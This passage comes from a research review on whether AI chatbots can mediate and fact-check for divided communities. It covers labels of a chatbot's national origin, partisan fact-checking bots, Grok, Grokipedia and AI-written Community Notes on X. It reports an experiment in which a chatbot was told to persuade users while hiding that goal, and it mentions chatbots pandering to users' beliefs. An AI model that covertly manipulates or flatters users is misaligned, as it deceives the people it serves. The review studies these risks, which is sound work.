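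The researchers also looked for resistance in participants' 1,209 replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated how far each reply agreed with the statement under discussion, without being shown which label the participant had seen. Agreement with the chatbot's side rose by about 9 points per round, more slowly in debates about surveillance (7 points) than in debates about social media (11.5). The label made no detectable difference. Explicit concessions roughly tripled after the first round, again regardless of label. Only ten replies disparaged the chatbot or its origin, six of them addressed to ZhengheAI and four to DiscoveryAI.

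A program that detects toxic language scored the social media debates much higher than the surveillance debates, mostly because participants kept repeating the word "stupid" from the statement they were discussing, not because they were more hostile. When the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, about 90% of the difference disappeared.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people treat a chatbot mainly as a tool, so its competence matters more than its intentions. Choung and colleagues had found that functionality trust had a larger total effect on people's intention to use smart technologies than human-like trust did. But in three of the four combinations of label and topic, neither kind of trust predicted how people's attitudes changed, so there is little direct evidence for this explanation.

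The exception was the group who discussed surveillance with the supposedly Chinese chatbot. Those with more functionality trust moved further toward its position, while those with more human-like trust moved less. Liu and colleagues speculate that people who saw the chatbot as sincere also saw it as sincerely committed to a rival country's values. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reports a related pattern in transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments. Some participants attributed human faults, such as gullibility, to the chatbot and used them as reasons to dismiss its arguments. Both accounts suggest that making a mediator seem more human could backfire, but Liu and colleagues found their pattern in an exploratory analysis and offer it only as a hypothesis.

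### How to show that a label made no difference

A non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect, because the study may have been too small to find one. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, illustrate this with an imaginary trial of meditation for back pain, in which pain falls 1.9 millimetres more on a 100-millimetre scale with meditation than without it. The difference is not significant, but meditation may still have an effect.

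Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. In the imaginary trial, an improvement has to be about 9 millimetres for patients to notice it, and the data rule out a difference that large. The researchers can then treat any benefit as too small to matter, even though they haven't shown it is exactly zero.

Liu and colleagues set their margin at 0.28 standard deviations in either direction. Their published statistics imply that the labels differed by about 0.10 standard deviations in attitude change, with a standard error of 0.10. The test measures how far this difference is from the edge of the margin:

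*t* = (margin − observed difference) / standard error = (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.10 ≈ 1.8

If the true difference were 0.28, a result this far below it would occur 3.7% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers could call the labels equivalent within their margin.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the equivalence margin on the smallest effect of interest. Liu and colleagues used the smallest effect their study was large enough to detect reliably, but a mediation team might care about a smaller one.

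They also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no difference / probability of the data if there is a difference

As *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* explains, this number measures how much the data should change the relative belief in the two hypotheses:

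odds afterwards = BF₀₁ × odds beforehand

For attitude change, the Bayes factor was 12 in favour of no difference. Someone who initially thought "no difference" and "a difference" equally likely should now favour "no difference" by 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. Someone who had favoured "a difference" by 4 to 1 should now favour "no difference" by 3 to 1.

| Comparison of the two labels | Equivalence test (*p*) | Bayes factor for no difference | Result |
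|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change, everyone | 0.037 | 12.0 | Equivalent within the margin |
| Attitude change, surveillance only | Not significant | 3.5 | Inconclusive |
| Attitude change, social media only | Not significant | 14.1 | Mixed |
| Functionality trust | 0.003 | 20.1 | Equivalent within the margin |
| Perceived objectivity | 0.063 | 9.0 | Narrowly missed equivalence |
| Change in agreement in the replies | 0.003 | 20.1 | Equivalent within the margin |
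| Counterarguments in the replies | 0.304 | 1.5 | Inconclusive |
| Anger in the replies | 0.189 | 3.1 | Inconclusive |

In this table, a small *p* is evidence that the labels had similar effects, the reverse of its usual role. The researchers approximated the Bayes factors with a method whose results cannot exceed the square root of the sample size, so 20.1 is the strongest possible result with 403 people.

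Participants made slightly fewer counterarguments against the Chinese chatbot, the opposite of what we would expect if they were resisting it more, and their replies to it were slightly angrier. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The evidence of no effect is therefore fairly good for the whole sample but much weaker for the political topic, which is closer to the disputes a mediator would face.

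### National pride and resistance

People high in collective narcissism believe that their nation is exceptional and deserves special treatment, and that others fail to recognise this. Liu and colleagues measured it with statements such as "My national group deserves special treatment." They had good reason to expect such people to resist ZhengheAI in particular. *'Sweet poison' and 'mild medicine'* reports that Americans high in collective narcissism are more likely to believe conspiracy theories about foreign governments, and that Chinese people high in it are more likely to believe them about the United States.

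In this experiment, people with more collective narcissism changed their attitudes less, whichever label they saw. The relationship was weak, and people who scored one standard deviation higher changed about two points less on the 100-point scale. A significant equivalence test and a Bayes factor of 19.7 both favoured no difference between the labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that people high in collective narcissism may be defensive about any outside attempt to change their minds.

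The researchers had not predicted this general resistance, and the evidence for it was not especially strong (*p* = 0.028), so the finding needs replication. If it holds up, choosing a model from a friendly country would do little to win over a community's most defensive members, who might resist correction even from their own country's chatbot.

### Why did a warning about party bias matter?

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strong warning of party bias removed 28% of ChatGPT's persuasive effect. The figures do not justify a sharp contrast in which Americans care whether a chatbot favours the other party but not whether it is Chinese.

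#### The results may not conflict

The published statistics from the nationality experiment make it possible to estimate how large a difference between the labels could have gone unnoticed:

| | Standard deviations of attitude change | Points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference between the labels | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.30 | −1.6 to 5.3 |
| Margin of the equivalence test | 0.28 | 5.0 |
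| Difference that a 28% loss would produce | 0.19 | 3.4 |

The test statistics behind this estimate give the size of the difference but not its direction. If the American chatbot was slightly more persuasive, the confidence interval easily includes a 28% loss for the Chinese one, but if the Chinese chatbot was, the interval excludes a loss that large. The equivalence test cannot rule out a 28% loss, because its margin would allow a loss of nearly 40%.

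The Bayes factor of 12 is less decisive than it looks, because it compares "no difference" with a vague alternative that includes very large effects. If "no difference" is compared specifically with a 28% loss, the result depends on which chatbot did slightly better. The data fit both hypotheses about equally well if it was the American one, but favour "no difference" by about 50 to 1 if it was the Chinese one.

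Nearly all of the observed difference came from the debates about surveillance, where the statistics imply a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations in one direction or the other. That gap is about as large as the effect of the strong party warning, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

The participants' replies provide stronger evidence against an effect. The labels made almost no difference to how much expressed agreement changed, and the researchers could rule out a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. But expressed agreement correlated only modestly with the opinion change that people reported, and the 28% figure comes from reported opinions.

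Sample size could therefore explain much of the apparent contrast. DiGiuseppe and Robison had about 535 people in each group. Liu and colleagues had 403 in total, which gave them only about an even chance of detecting a 28% loss. They would have needed more than 800 people for an 80% chance.

#### An accusation gives people a reason for suspicion

If the two cues do have different effects, the most plausible reason is that the party warning described a supposed problem with the chatbot's training data, while the Chinese label left people to decide why the chatbot's origin should matter.

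A British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) supports this explanation. In July 2026, 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and was instructed to persuade people with facts while hiding that it was trying to persuade them.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0 to 100 scale) |
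|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus its instructions to persuade and to hide that goal | 6.3 points |

Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference on its own, but showing people its instructions halved its persuasive effect. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. However, nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without a label, so they learned little from the label, whereas ZhengheAI's supposed nationality was new information. The British result therefore shows that knowing a chatbot's purpose can matter a great deal, but not that people will ignore simply being told where a chatbot comes from.

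An origin that seems harmless could become a problem for a mediator once an opponent gives people a reason to be suspicious of it. Telling people that ZhengheAI is Chinese might have little effect, but telling them that its developer trained it to favour China's position might have much more. Neither experiment on source cues tested such a claim.

#### A familiar company and an invented one

ChatGPT was already famous, whereas ZhengheAI was invented, so nobody could have had any experience of it. A real company's reputation might give people a reason to be suspicious. The light party warning worked almost as well without mentioning Sam Altman, but both warnings named ChatGPT, so we can't tell from them whether the same accusation would work against an invented product.

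The party experiment also had an unwarned group for comparison, whereas Liu and colleagues had no unlabelled group and could only compare the two labels. If some Americans distrust their own country's AI companies, both labels could have reduced persuasion without creating a difference between them.

#### A political opponent and a foreign rival

Liu and colleagues suggest that China may feel abstract to most Americans, while the opposing party provokes immediate hostility. This explanation is plausible, but the more detailed results do not support it. The party warning had no detectably larger effect on people who were more hostile to the other party, and the Chinese label did not matter more to people high in collective narcissism. If hostility explained why a source cue works, both effects should have been larger in those groups. Tests of this kind can miss moderate differences, so the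 results weaken the explanation but do not rule it out.

#### The topic and the chatbot's apparent interests

The topics may matter more. In the party experiment, the strong warning's estimated effect was close to zero on two of the six economic beliefs, although the groups were too small to show that the effect differed by topic. Liu and colleagues chose two controversial topics, but neither was a dispute between the United States and China. They expect a foreign label to matter more when the chatbot's country would benefit from its argument, as it might in a debate about trade, Taiwan or competition over technology.

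The surveillance debates could also have combined opposite effects. Americans who opposed state surveillance might have been suspicious when a Chinese source defended it, while those who supported it might have found the same source surprisingly candid when it argued against it. If suspicion reduced persuasion and apparent candour increased it, the average for the topic would understate both effects. Testing this would require a larger sample and separate results for each group.

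### When people can refuse the model

The researchers assigned each participant a chatbot, and nobody could ask for a different one. Liu and colleagues conclude that labels disclosing a model's origin may offer weak protection against foreign influence. That may be true once a conversation has started, but a label could still help people avoid starting one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge the same limitation in their own experiment, where a real audience could have ignored the campaign or left sooner.

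National origin seems to affect how people judge a model before they use it. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Edmund Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment that attributed an identical model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng reports that people judged AI partly by the geopolitical identity they associated with it. This fits the lower human-like trust in ZhengheAI and doesn't rule out that its arguments persuaded people anyway.

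A poll by the research company Public First found a similar pattern. According to The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most, and 19% of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net scores, the percentage who trusted a country's models minus the percentage who distrusted them. The United States scored +16 and China −8. The poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, none of them China.

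In mediation, the parties must accept a model before they hear its arguments, and they may refuse one they think is competent because they doubt its developer's intentions. Human-like trust is arguably closer to perceived legitimacy than attitude change is, so the small drop in that trust could matter more for mediation than the finding that persuasion was similar. But Liu and colleagues did not ask whether participants would accept the chatbot as a mediator, so this is a guess.

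The experiment also covered only one side of the rivalry. Chinese participants might have reacted differently to an American label, and people in a third country might have objected to both. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes interviews in which some Chinese users said they felt safer with domestic tools because their data would stay in China. One office worker in Pudong, Shanghai, also thought a Chinese chatbot understood her society better and could offer her some protection as a citizen if something went wrong. Balanced and persuasive answers from an American model might not resolve her concern about where her data went.

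## Partisan chatbots, Grok and AI-written Community Notes: fact-checking for divided users

If people on each side prefer a chatbot from their own camp, the simplest response is to give each side its own. Kydd's theory suggests that each side would also find unwelcome news more believable from its own chatbot. The opposite arrangement is a single text, published only after both sides approve it. The best evidence on the two arrangements comes from fact-checking, which is only part of a mediator's job, but one that opponents are especially likely to fight over.

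### A chatbot for each side

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans access to two fact-checking chatbots, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1. Each was told to convey its side's principles and could search only news sites that shared its leaning.

The researchers did not tell participants which way each chatbot leaned, but most worked it out correctly. Participants saw examples of the news outlets each chatbot used, such as The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones for the left-leaning one, and Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax for the right-leaning one. Citations in the answers also had blue or red badges.

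Participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline, and it began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. Afterwards, they rated the headline again. In the first study, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose a chatbot and used it for all eight.

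| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For false headlines, it made no detectable difference how far people thought the chatbot was from their own politics. For true headlines in the first study, it mattered a little. If *H* is the distance between a participant's politics and the headline's on a seven-point scale, the researchers' model implies that

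change in trust for each extra point of distance from the chatbot = 0.099 − 0.051*H*

When a headline is four points from a participant's politics, each extra point of political distance between the participant and the chatbot reduces the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. A chatbot that seems four points more distant would therefore add about 0.4 points less trust, a sizeable part of the average gain of 0.93. For headlines close to the participant's politics, the formula predicts slightly larger gains from more distant chatbots, but direct comparisons found no reliable difference.

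This is only weak support for Kydd's argument. When a true headline favored the other party, chatbots at a moderate political distance from the participant raised trust more than more distant ones did. The chatbots that seemed closest to the participant had no clear advantage over either group.

#### What people chose

Given a choice, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So more than a third of conservatives chose a fact-checker that relied on outlets such as MSNBC. Offering separate chatbots may therefore suit liberals better than conservatives.

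The researchers had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. They also required each participant to consult a chatbot, so the study could not measure any effect of people refusing to consult one.

The results are reassuring about partisan chatbots mainly because these two usually gave the same verdict. Both had instructions to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%.

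Suppose instead that one chatbot calls a true headline true and the other calls it false. Based on the first study's averages, two people who began with the same rating would end up almost two points apart on a five-point scale. This estimate is rough because the chatbots' mistakes were not random and may have been on harder headlines. If two communities each had their own fact-checker, the main danger would be that the fact-checkers disagree, since people tend to believe whichever one they use.

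A single chatbot could cause the same problem if it tailored its answers to each user's beliefs, a risk that *AI Pandering* (2026) raises for ChatGPT and Grok.

### Who asks Grok, and who trusts it

X users can ask for a fact-check by tagging Grok in a reply. Elon Musk owns both Grok and X and is openly partisan. His America PAC reported spending more than $270 million in the 2024 and 2026 election cycles.

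*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyzes more than 1.5 million such requests made to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both chatbots were available on X, so the overall partisan makeup of X's users cannot explain both patterns.

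Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so Republicans who ask Grok do not always get the answer they might want. On posts that both had checked, the chatbots agreed 53% of the time, and 14% of the time one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Two communities that used different chatbots would therefore get conflicting verdicts fairly often.

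Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when the researchers revealed which chatbot had written them, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks, though not to Perplexity's.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a real developer's name can matter. The experiment with a supposedly Chinese chatbot used an invented company, whereas most Americans presumably have an opinion of Musk. Renault and colleagues do not give the size of the partisan split in their summary, so it is hard to compare with the 28% loss of persuasion in the ChatGPT experiment.

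Opinion polls add little because the two results below do not measure trust in Grok by party. YouGov (2026) found that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust AI in general, so a Republican's trust in Grok may have nothing to do with Musk. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that only 8% of American adults ever use Grok.

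Grok's reputation among Republicans may also depend on whether its verdicts agree with their views. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people tended to rate an automated fact-checker as less reliable when it contradicted their position on gun control. The tendency was stronger when they had read that the system was 67% accurate rather than 97%. A community may therefore trust its own side's chatbot less if the chatbot correctly contradicts the community's views.

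### Grokipedia, a reference work from the same developer

Musk's company also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model and presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians five days after the November midterms.

For each sentence, they used a program to estimate the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. A biography's "lean" is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. Wikipedia, for example, reports neutrally that the Republican governor Mike DeWine signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

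In an earlier comparison in February, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans. For Democrats, the figure was 53%, and the average difference was almost zero. To explain this, the researchers used a score for each politician's votes in Congress, where negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative. For the 1,022 politicians with such a score, *x*, the November difference between the encyclopedias was approximately

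Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227*x*

Grokipedia's biography of a conservative with a score of 0.6 leans 0.20 further right, while its biography of a liberal at −0.6 leans 0.07 further left. The difference disappears at a score of about −0.3, which helps explain why Democrats showed almost no average change.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party. This fits the slope, but a politician exactly in the middle still gets a biography that leans 0.067 further right than Wikipedia's. The study uses Wikipedia only as a point of comparison, so it cannot show which encyclopedia is more neutral. The program also cannot reliably distinguish a biased sentence from one that accurately describes a conservative position.

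The researchers found no sign that Grokipedia described the candidates Musk had backed more favorably. The rightward shift was about the same for Republicans in races where his PAC had spent at least $100,000 as for those in similarly contested races where it spent nothing. An owner's politics therefore don't reliably predict the details of what a model writes.

One possible explanation is that the model describes each politician as that politician's supporters would. A mediator that did this would please each community when writing about its own leaders and annoy it when writing about the other side's. Grokipedia doesn't require both parties to approve a biography, so it has nothing to correct this bias.

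### Notes that both sides must approve

X applies a stricter test to Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The Israeli and Palestinian organisers borrowed the ranking method used for Community Notes.

In July 2025, X announced a pilot in which AI systems could write Community Notes too. It promised that humans would still be in charge, which Indicator, a publication about online deception, called "a classic case of protesting too much". The first AI writer started that September. By November, the top contributor was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had published 1,143 notes, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025).

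X then became the main author itself. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), employees of Musk's company describe its "Community Writer", which wrote 52% of the notes shown on X in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. Users indicate that a post may be misleading, by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true.
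2. A program predicts which of these posts are likely to end up with an approved note.
3. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. X trained one of them on what raters had previously found helpful.
4. Other models reject drafts that are unlikely to win approval.
5. Volunteers rate the notes that remain. A program withdraws those that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

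X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit, depending on its "hit rate":

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes with a result or enough ratings

If raters find 15 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no consensus on the other 80, the writer's hit rate is 10%. A writer with that rate may publish 50 notes a day, while one with a rate of 20% may publish 500. This gives developers a strong reason to write notes that appeal to both sides.

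#### Do raters know who wrote a note?

X labels AI-generated notes in purple text on the rating form. Miller and colleagues do not say that the label names the model or the company. If it doesn't, a rater who distrusts Musk could approve a note without realising that his company's model wrote it. Because X labels every AI-written note, the ratings cannot show how the same notes would be rated without the label.

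#### How AI-written notes compare with human ones

The best comparison comes from outside the company. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same set of posts.

When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher than the human notes. However, 13% of the AI notes appeared on X, compared with 18% of the human notes. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and their notes typically got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

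Raters were more likely to say the AI notes cited good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. They were also more likely to say no note was needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Li and Bakker report that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum. This is true of the averages for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, but their main model shows a less even pattern. With ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), it estimates the advantage of an AI note as

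advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*x* − 0.190*x*²

Here *x* is the rater's political position as X infers it from past ratings, with negative numbers on the left.

| Rater's position | Estimated advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | +0.05 |
| −0.4 | +0.11 |
| 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | +0.04 |
| 0.8 | −0.09 |

Raters far to the right apparently preferred human notes, although a simple curve like this is least reliable at the ends. One possible reason is that the AI cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes much more often than people did, and conservatives tend to distrust fact-checking sites such as Snopes.

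In a later comparison, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that 14.1% of AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones were rated helpful (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*). This shows that many people on X will approve a text they know a machine has written. It does not show that AI writes better notes in general, because the figures cover different posts and AI writers have to filter their drafts to keep their quotas.

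People were much less successful when they worked with the AI. In February 2026, X introduced "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. The revisions made the notes more helpful, but only 1.8% of versions reached helpful status. Half of the versions had five raters or fewer, and most people who rated a first version did not rate the second. The raters were also more politically polarised than those of ordinary notes. About 5% of suggestions objected to using AI at all. Grok rarely acted on these, which is unlikely to win over the objectors.

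### Can cross-party approval make up for a distrusted developer?

Opposing sides seem able to accept a single note without relying entirely on trust in whoever wrote it. Musk's company writes roughly half of the notes that X shows, and each of them has satisfied people who usually disagree. That test should be hard for a biased draft to pass, whoever wrote it. The notes are also short and cite sources, so raters can check a claim without trusting its author.

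However, the raters are people who have chosen to stay on X and volunteer, and those most hostile to Musk may have left. The evidence also leaves out the much larger number of people who only read the notes, and they may still distrust a note that raters on both sides have approved.

Requiring cross-party approval makes each published note more credible, but it also leaves many falsehoods uncorrected. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% had a visible note, and Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with a note. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a study by the company NewsGuard before the midterms found no note on 93.1% of false claims about the elections, including some that Musk had promoted.

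Those gaps could favour one side. Suppose each party's supporters post 100 falsehoods, and an AI writer drafts notes on 60 from one party and 20 from the other. If raters approve one draft in ten, six corrections will appear against the first party and two against the second. Each note may be accurate and acceptable to both sides, yet the first party could legitimately complain that its supporters were corrected three times as often. No evidence shows that X's writer selects posts this way, and its code is public. But a mediation team that relied on joint approval would also need to check which subjects its model raised.

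#### Control of the rules

X operates the six AI writers that dominate the programme, as DiResta, who built a rival one, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). X also supplies the posts to AI writers and decides how to count the ratings. If X could secretly change the count, cross-party approval would offer little protection against the company.

The main safeguard is that X publishes the scoring code and the ratings. De and colleagues used them to recalculate the helpfulness of notes across the programme's whole history, so outsiders have a good chance of detecting it if X secretly changed the scoring. They could not prevent X from changing it openly, and X could also stop publishing the data.

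One rule shows how much power this gives the company. Volunteers can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X never displays them. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on posts that users had questioned. Of the questioned posts that Grok judged true or false, it called 51% true, so the rule excludes a common kind of useful answer. The rule dates from before Musk bought the company, and there is no reason to think it was partisan. Still, a mediator under the same rule could tell a community that its opponents were wrong but never that they were right.

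#### If one side stops rating

Cross-party approval also requires both parties to keep taking part. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell relative to their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X, according to another Indicator report. People may have preferred a chatbot's immediate answer to a slow process that depended on volunteers. These figures do not show whether one party withdrew faster than the other.

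If most left-leaning raters quit, X's formula might find too little agreement between left and right, so fewer notes would appear. Alternatively, because the formula infers the main line of disagreement from the ratings, it might start to treat moderate and hard-line conservatives as the two sides. Notes that both groups liked could then pass with almost no support from liberals. The second outcome would be worse, because the notes would still appear to have cross-party approval.

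A side that stays can also reject every correction of its own politicians. Any rule that requires both sides' approval gives each side a veto, and a community that expects to lose the argument over the facts has an obvious reason to use it.

Counting each side separately, as the Israeli and Palestinian organisers did, would reveal when one side had withdrawn, which a combined count could hide. X could do this by asking raters which party they support and publishing how many from each approved a note, though some people would probably lie to influence the result.
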